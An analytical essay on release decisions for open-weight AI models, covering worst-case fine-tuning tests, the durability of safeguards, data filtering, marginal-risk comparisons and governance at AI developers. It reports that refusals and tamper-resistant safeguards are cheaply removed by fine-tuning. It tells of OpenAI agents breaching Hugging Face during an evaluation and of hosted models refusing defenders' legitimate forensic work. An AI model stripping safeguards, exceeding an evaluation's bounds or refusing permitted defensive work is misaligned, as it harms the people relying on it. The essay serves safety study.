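OpenAI had asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11. It made several substantial changes, such as adding training material on faulty protocols and building TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers.

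METR's (2025) review mainly criticized OpenAI for never publishing clear criteria for calling a model High. This affects the whole argument, which concludes that the modified model is below High because it did worse than o3, and o3 was itself rated below High. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA, so the rating seemed to depend heavily on one set of 108 questions. OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through a holistic process. It later added that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but not the thresholds OpenAI compared them with. METR suggested that developers could at least show outside reviewers their concrete thresholds before running the tests.

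The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to how the published paper differed from an earlier draft. METR describes one danger that the study left out. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then modify further. Since the start-up would have done the expensive part, the attacker would need less skill and money than OpenAI assumed.

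Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber training data contained no real zero-days, that their tools were basic, and that they did not try giving the model the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Each of these weaknesses would tend to make their estimate of the worst case too low.

No model in OpenAI's study could complete a single simulated attack, but open-weight models became far better at hacking over the next year. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. Its authors work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but others have reached similar conclusions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an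 October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases.

A model no better than o3 is now well behind the best open models. The gpt-oss weights might also yield more today than they did in 2025, because OpenAI used o3 to write some of its practice material and an attacker could now use a much stronger model. Few attackers would bother, though, when they could start from GLM-5.3.

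### Inkling, and how rare such tests are

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of two models in 2026, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it tested them. Its staff tested the models for weapons knowledge, offensive hacking and ordinary misuse, and tried harmful requests in 17 languages through text, images and sound. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, while FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

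The company also fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking evaluations on the copies. It reports that they gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. This conclusion depends on which models people can already download.

The Inkling tests covered more kinds of harm than the gpt-oss study but probably tested the worst case less thoroughly. Thinking Machines describes the first stage of a worst-case fine-tuning test, training its models to comply, but not the second, training them to become better at biology or hacking. For gpt-oss, the second stage made little difference in hacking and some difference in biology, so it is unclear whether the omission matters. The company published no scores and did not describe the attacker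 it assumed, which makes its conclusion hard to check. It says it plans to publish a fuller framework with conditions for stopping a release.

Even this much testing is unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four evaluation approaches suited to such models and finds that only one family satisfied all four, while most satisfied none. It argues that current evaluation practices, which developers largely designed for closed models, overlook risks specific to open ones.

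An untested model isn't necessarily dangerous, and many small models may be harmless however anyone modifies them. Spending a million dollars to attack a model that can barely write a working program would be wasteful. Developers can keep the effort in proportion by starting with the cheap stage. If a model without refusals still scores far below the threshold, and below models that have already been thoroughly tested, the developer can reasonably stop there. If it scores anywhere near the threshold, the developer should pay for the second stage before publishing the model.

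### How a test can miss later gains

The difficulty with that advice is knowing how near is too near. Z.AI's experience in 2026 suggests that the distance should be large. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. A base model is what comes out of the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training covers everything the developer teaches it afterwards. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", the company wrote in a launch post quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The German site behind KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduced these scores from the model card:

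| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

GLM-5.3 improved only modestly at finding flaws, where GLM-5.2 was already strong, but its scores for exploiting them more than doubled on one benchmark and more than tripled on the other. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example allowed 12 points for what fine-tuning might add, but GLM-5.3 gained 30 on ExploitBench. According to the model card, cyber ability developed faster than Z.AI had expected, and the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for further safety work. If Z.AI did not foresee the jump in its own model, a small team running a test before release could easily miss it too.

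This seems to conflict with the gpt-oss study, in which extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Wallace and colleagues had expected this because gpt-oss had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. But they trained it narrowly on hacking puzzles, while most of the failures they saw came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Z.AI's post-training made GLM-5.3 much better at complex programming and long tasks in general, and its hacking seems to have improved along with them. A worst-case fine-tuning test that trains only on the dangerous subject may therefore fail to fix the general weaknesses that most limit the model.

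This comparison is limited because the two models are different and Z.AI may have spent far more than the attacker in OpenAI's study could. But Tse and colleagues include actors with resources comparable to the original developer's in their top tier of threats, and Z.AI's result shows what such an actor can do starting from the same base model. Any company that wants a better coding assistant has a reason to do this kind of training, even without malicious intent, and might publish the result.

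Developers can make the test more informative by including general training on long tasks and recording how the score changes as they spend more. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score understates the worst case. METR asked OpenAI for similar curves showing how performance changes when a model gets more computing time to answer, and OpenAI supplied them for one evaluation.

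### Which safeguards survive modification

Trained refusals do not survive modification of the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, removing them takes a few hundred examples and costs a few hundred dollars. Researchers have tried to train models with tamper-resistant safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

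Some of these methods looked better in their inventors' tests than in later ones. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented a technique called TAR as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such claims later that year in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that they and a later group found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

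Tests of durability can mislead in several ways. A safeguard may have held only because the testers stopped early. One proof of concept from 2025 tried at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights), so its results don't show what would happen at 5,000. A low score on dangerous questions may also mean that the method damaged the model generally, in which case some ordinary fine-tuning might repair it. The questions can also be flawed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

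#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). One model was trained on all of the text. For the others, a program searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the suspect documents to a small AI classifier, which kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

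On the harder form of the biology test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

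They also withstood harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so a safeguard that ordinary fine-tuning destroys would soon be missing from many copies, even if no one meant harm.

Still, each 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or 34 chip-hours. The attacker in the gpt-oss study had at least a million dollars, enough to buy 100,000 chip-hours at $10 each, roughly 3,000 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering makes an attack more expensive, but it didn't test whether filtering would stop a well-funded team.

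The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking helped the models resist using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little here, because a person who can find the document can also read it. That is reasonable for a simple fact, but less so for a difficult protocol that a capable model could explain and help carry out. Since many people now give models access to web search, the developer of a filtered model should test it with search switched on.

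Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found them about equally good at biology. The halving may have left enough for the model to learn from, or a larger model may fill the gaps by reasoning, which Thinking Machines raises as an open question. *Deep Ignorance* cannot show whether larger models do this, because the models it tested were small and not especially capable.

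How well filtering works also depends on the ability the developer wants to remove. Much of biology consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents that a filter can catch. Hacking relies more on programming skill, applied to a hostile purpose. GLM-5.3 seems to have improved at hacking because it improved at programming, and no developer of a coding model will filter code out of the training data.

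#### Keeping the dangerous part separate

A more selective approach would be to build a model from separable modules, so that the developer can withhold the dangerous part and publish the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simple version for hosted models. The provider filters sensitive knowledge out of the training data, stores it in a separate database, and gives the model access to that database only when serving trusted users. A developer could extend the idea to open weights by publishing the filtered model and keeping the database private.

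A more ambitious design would confine the knowledge to one part of the network during training and delete that part from the public copy. One training run could then produce a full version for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. The design would work only if the knowledge stayed in that part and an attacker could not cheaply train a replacement for it. A developer would have to check both conditions with a worst-case fine-tuning test of the reduced model. Like any filtered model, the reduced one could still use documents that a user supplied.

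### When a retested model could come off hold

A developer that gets an alarming result may put the release on hold until certain conditions are met. One possible condition is that the developer changes the model and the new version passes. For an open-weight model, the change must survive modification. More refusal training does not meet that requirement, however well the model then behaves in ordinary use. Z.AI did extra safety work on GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated attacks, using simple techniques. Even if the safeguards had held, a user could have fine-tuned the refusals away.

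The developer then needs to repeat the whole worst-case fine-tuning test on the changed model. The retest should use at least as large a budget as the test that caused the hold, add any better methods developed since, and let the model search the web and read supplied documents. Otherwise the score may fall only because the testers tried less hard. The developer should set the passing score before the retest and share it with an outside reviewer, as METR recommended to OpenAI, because a company that has already waited months will be tempted to accept a borderline result.

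Filtering the training data is the most promising change for biology, but if a model has already learned from the unwanted text, the developer has to train a replacement from the beginning. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. The replacement also needs the full set of tests again. A developer that hopes to publish weights would do better to filter before the first training run, when filtering adds around 1% to the compute.

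Thinking Machines points out that a hold can also end without any change to the model, because a model that is too risky today may become less so as defences improve. For hacking, better defences may be the more realistic route, since software companies can fix the flaws the model can find, but nobody has yet shown how to remove offensive skill from a strong coding model in a way that lasts.

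## Comparing a model with what is already available

A developer may still want to publish a model that gets a worrying test result, arguing that people can already download something just as dangerous. What matters then is the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) with the principle that anyone judging an open model must measure its risk against the model's substitutes. Kapoor and colleagues also traced the benefits and harms of openness to the same two features: users can customise an open model, and its developer can barely monitor them.

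### How the comparison works

The developer starts by choosing a baseline, which for an open release is most obviously the best open-weight model people can already download, along with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Hosted models are usually more capable, but a provider can refuse a request or close an account, so they are substitutes only for people who can get around those controls. A developer that counts every hosted model as freely available will therefore understate what its release adds. It should still count some of them, because some attackers can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, and leaving them all out would overstate what the release adds.

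Next, the developer runs the same tests on both models under the same conditions to measure the difference. For open-weight models, that means fine-tuning both. A developer that fine-tunes only its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, will tend to overstate the difference, which errs on the side of caution. If it tests the rival model more thoroughly than its own, it could miss a real increase in dangerous capabilities.

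The developer then has to ask who would gain an ability they lacked, because very different groups of people may be able to use two models with equal scores. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A model with the same scores that ran on a single desktop computer would not raise the best available score, but it would give the ability to many more people.

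OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because of such a comparison and partly because it found that even the retrained model was below High. If the model had reached High, OpenAI would have had only the comparison with other open models to justify the release.

Thinking Machines relied more heavily on marginal risk for Inkling, because its two models were not among the most capable. The company considers it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities. It also considered whether Inkling would make a harmful ability easier to use because it handles images and sound, is easy to customise or is accessible. It decided that Inkling would not, because people could already download models that were at least as strong in the dangerous subjects, and defenders were already dealing with those models.

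Thinking Machines expects this balance to change as its models approach the frontier. The argument works for a developer whose models trail others, but a developer about to publish the strongest open-weight model yet will, by definition, exceed what is already available, and needs another way to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

If a leading company made its best hosted model downloadable today, the best model the public can download would improve by roughly the current gap between open and hosted models. That gap also roughly indicates how long withholding a frontier model can keep its abilities from the public, since other developers' open models will probably catch up.

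The most careful public measurement for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI ran open and hosted models on the same tasks, found the earlier hosted model that each open model matched, and counted the months between their release dates. One set of 70 short tasks ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, matched the best hosted models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a hosted model released five months earlier.

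AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the leaders in hacking when it was released.

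AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its tests of models from January to September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a model might fail from difficulty with long tasks rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. A separate assessment by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is consistent with AISI's findings, at least on the short tasks. It found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

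An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 71 runs with V4-Pro.

Later measurements give broadly similar gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger defences and judged that the gap had "broadly held". For general ability, Epoch AI averaged the lag of the best open models since January, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to match hosted models' earlier scores.

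| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the hosted model's release to the open weights |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
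| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Models only a few months apart can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In April 2026, two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AISI had seen. Three months later, British and American government testers compared the new Kimi K3 with the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models reached step 28.5, although K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries.

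This difference did not last. Fasano and colleagues reported on GLM-5.3's exploits in September, only about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The gap also depends on developers' own release decisions, which they use it to justify. It exists because the companies with the strongest models keep the weights private, and it would close as soon as one of them published its best model.

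### Small steps that add up

The main objection to judging each release by its margin over existing models is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule lets developers publish a model if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open-weight model on some test of dangerous ability. The best one scores 40, and ten developers in turn publish open-weight models that each score 3 points more than the last. All ten obey the rule, but the best open-weight model now scores 70. If experts believe that a model scoring 60 gives novices serious help, the seventh release passed that level at 61, though its developer could truthfully say that it had added little.

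Something similar happened in 2026, though with larger steps. On ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July. Z.AI reported a score of 54% for GLM-5.3, which people could download by September. Moonshot could have described Kimi K3 as an 8-point step and Z.AI could have described GLM-5.3 as a 22-point step, but together they raised the best open-weight score by 30 points in about three months.

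A supporter of the marginal test can reply that the tenth developer does not control the total. If it holds its model back, people still have one that scores 67, so the hold prevents only the last 3-point increase. Defences may also improve over the series, because software companies can use the earlier models to find and fix flaws. A model that scores 70 might therefore do less damage at the end of the series than it would have at the start.

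This is a good answer for the tenth developer but a poor justification for the rule. A government or industry body that sets a rule for all ten developers is choosing the total rise, even if unintentionally. A company that publishes several models in a row and uses its own last release as the baseline is doing the same. The argument about defences depends on pace, because hospitals and small firms may be able to adapt to a 30-point rise over ten years but not over three months.

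Suppose the rule also sets a fixed ceiling, forbidding any open release that scores above 60. The first six developers can still publish, which brings the best score to 58. The seventh cannot, because its model scores 61, even though that is only 3 points above the best available. The total rise is 18 points instead of 30.

If one developer ignores the ceiling and publishes a model that scores 70, those who still observe it give up the benefits of publishing models that score between 60 and 70 while preventing little additional harm. They could make an exception for models no stronger than those already public, but then the least careful developer would set the limit for everybody.

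It would be more sensible to raise the ceiling only on evidence that defences have improved, not just because a competitor has released something. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology already works partly like this. Below the ceiling, the marginal comparison can still show that a modest model isn't worth months of extra testing.

### Who loses when a developer withholds the weights

Commey asks whom a developer delays by keeping a model's weights private. The paper's mathematical model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software, often with little money.

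Commey models a laboratory that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence and commits to one of four policies. It can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with minimal restrictions. Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one stays constant from month to month, that the two groups search independently, and that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing.

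If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected ability after t years, where q is how useful the model is to that group. The next table applies this formula to Commey's illustrative rates with t = 1 and assumes the model is equally useful to every group.

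| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share of the model's usefulness that publishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100% |

On these figures, withholding hurts defenders more than it hurts the sophisticated attackers who worry governments most. More generally, restriction gives an advantage in access over time to whichever group, sophisticated attackers or defenders, finds substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, publishing adds almost four times as much ability to attackers as to defenders.

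Withholding a model hinders opportunistic attackers most, because they have no other way to get its capabilities. The decision therefore depends on whether the harm they would do with the model outweighs the protection that defenders would build with it. A single successful biological attack might be catastrophic, so keeping the model from these attackers could justify withholding it even if every state programme already had an equivalent.

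Commey then derives conditions under which publishing is better overall. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to ability, the case for publishing gets stronger as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, because withholding then achieves less. Publishing may become the better policy above a certain rate, which is usually lower when many independent defenders add real protection. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is severe enough, controlled access remains better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

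A head start for selected defenders works only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers need three months, the chance of success falls to 11%, and extending the head start would barely improve it.

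Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Safeguards can be worth including even if experts can remove them, because they deter casual misuse. The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The percentages are also not probabilities that a policy is right.

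The model is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to know than for choosing a policy. Nobody has measured how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute, and Commey warns that AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months between release dates does not measure this. The assumption that the two groups search independently is also doubtful. When Z.AI or Moonshot publishes a strong AI model, both groups can download it on the same day. If people mainly get substitutes this way, the two groups wait about equally long, and the difference between them comes from how quickly each can put the AI model to use.

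### Whether openness favours defenders

This question became a public dispute in July 2026. Many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights after reports that US officials might restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They argued that such models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

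Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It accepted much of the letter's argument about access, competition and control, but thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, it said a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions.

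Both sides have money at stake. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that publishing weights can undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. Neither motive is evidence of who is right, so the evidence has to come from cases.

Supporters of openness most readily cite the break-in at Hugging Face that same month, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, reconstruct what had happened and find which credentials the attacker had compromised. They first tried leading hosted models, which refused to help because the providers' safeguards treated the real attack commands and exploit code in the requests as an attack. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own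 machines, which also kept sensitive evidence from reaching another company.

The attacker in this case was mainly an unpublished OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards, and the defenders used open weights. The case shows that safeguards can block the people they should protect, but it is weaker evidence about what developers should publish. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused, and nobody ran a controlled comparison of the models, so it isn't clear how often safeguards block defenders. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, or that responders could hold a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing it. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems and having a self-hosted model in reserve.

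The benefits of a release should also be measured against what existing models already provide. GLM-5.2 was already public and worked well enough, so a developer that wants to publish a much stronger model has to show what defenders could do with it that they can't do with GLM-5.2.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about hacking, since a software company that finds a flaw first can fix it for all its users, but the fix protects only those who have installed it. Attackers can cheaply exploit the delay before users install it. The Firefox exploits in Epoch AI's report cost roughly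 $1,000 each.

Experience with GLM-5.3 has not yet settled the matter. In autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. Over a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of the disaster some people had predicted. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. Lambert also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. An attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit a malicious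 website.

A wave of disclosed software flaws is hard to interpret, because it can also come from defenders finding and fixing them. A few months without a hacking disaster is also very weak evidence about biology, where there is no equivalent of a software update and the first serious failure could be enormous. A developer should therefore make the comparison separately for each kind of harm, and should not use evidence that open models help network defenders to justify publishing a model that is dangerous in biology.

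## Who decides inside the developer

At the large AI companies, the company's own executives make the final decision on a release. The companies differ in who advises those executives, who is told of the decision before the release, and who is told only afterwards. Whether people are told before or after matters most when the model's weights are released openly.

### OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive

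OpenAI begins with automated tests, using warning levels set in advance. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviewed gpt-oss. Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in 2025, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include attack exercises by experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence that the planned safeguards work. Publishing the weights of a model that OpenAI already hosts can require a new review.

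The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. Management appoints the advisory group's members for renewable one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group's advice may well influence decisions in practice, but a member who keeps recommending delays depends on the executives responsible for the delayed launches for reappointment.

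The board of directors has more formal power. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. However, the framework does not require the committee to approve a release in advance. The board could have a hosted model withdrawn after launch, but it would have to intervene before an open model's weights were released.

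The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit exercises less oversight than intended under the restructuring agreements, and thinks it may lack the staff and access that oversight requires. The campaign concedes that much of the relevant information isn't public, so its assessment is tentative.

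OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, it publishes its results and reasons, sometimes with redactions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also requires a written justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Identifying these conditions would be particularly useful before publishing weights, because the developer could not withdraw the model if, say, a cheaper method of fine-tuning later made it dangerous.

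The Astra case shows part of this procedure in use. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release because of that finding and the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause or what the Safety Advisory Group advised. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after the Astra finding.

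Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

One of the August changes makes some staff responsible for stopping work themselves. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model in training has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, when there is doubt about a release, the advisory group can ask for more tests, but the chief executive still decides. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing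 any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. Afterwards they share the report, the criticism and their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

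Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than for each model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the full report. Now at least 200 employees receive it, and most staff get a version with a few redactions.

The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead. This exception is sensible, since a company can stretch that argument further than most other arguments. In other cases, they learn of the decision after the executives have made it, which may be soon enough for a hosted model. A developer that used this procedure for open weights would need to have its board review the decision before the weights were published.

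### Google DeepMind, Meta and developers with thinner procedures

METR found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind and Meta both had conditions for halting deployment and development. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a corporate governance body was to approve a written safety case before the general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds. Under Meta's, a leadership team would decide whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta also said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. At both companies, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who make these decisions work for the developer.

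Several prominent open-weight developers had not published even this much. METR's list of twelve companies with safety policies does not include Z.AI, DeepSeek or Moonshot. A company can still act without a published policy, as Z.AI did in 2026 when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. But outsiders don't know in advance who would order such a delay or what result would extend it. The framework that Z.AI later wrote with Concordia AI partly addresses this by giving developers a way to sort models into zones.

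### The Seoul promise and rivals' releases

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Z.AI (then called Zhipu AI), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

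The promise is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. By December 2025, METR had counted nine published policies with conditions for halting deployment, so fewer than half of the 20 signatories had explained publicly when they would hold back a release.

Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI describes it, required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

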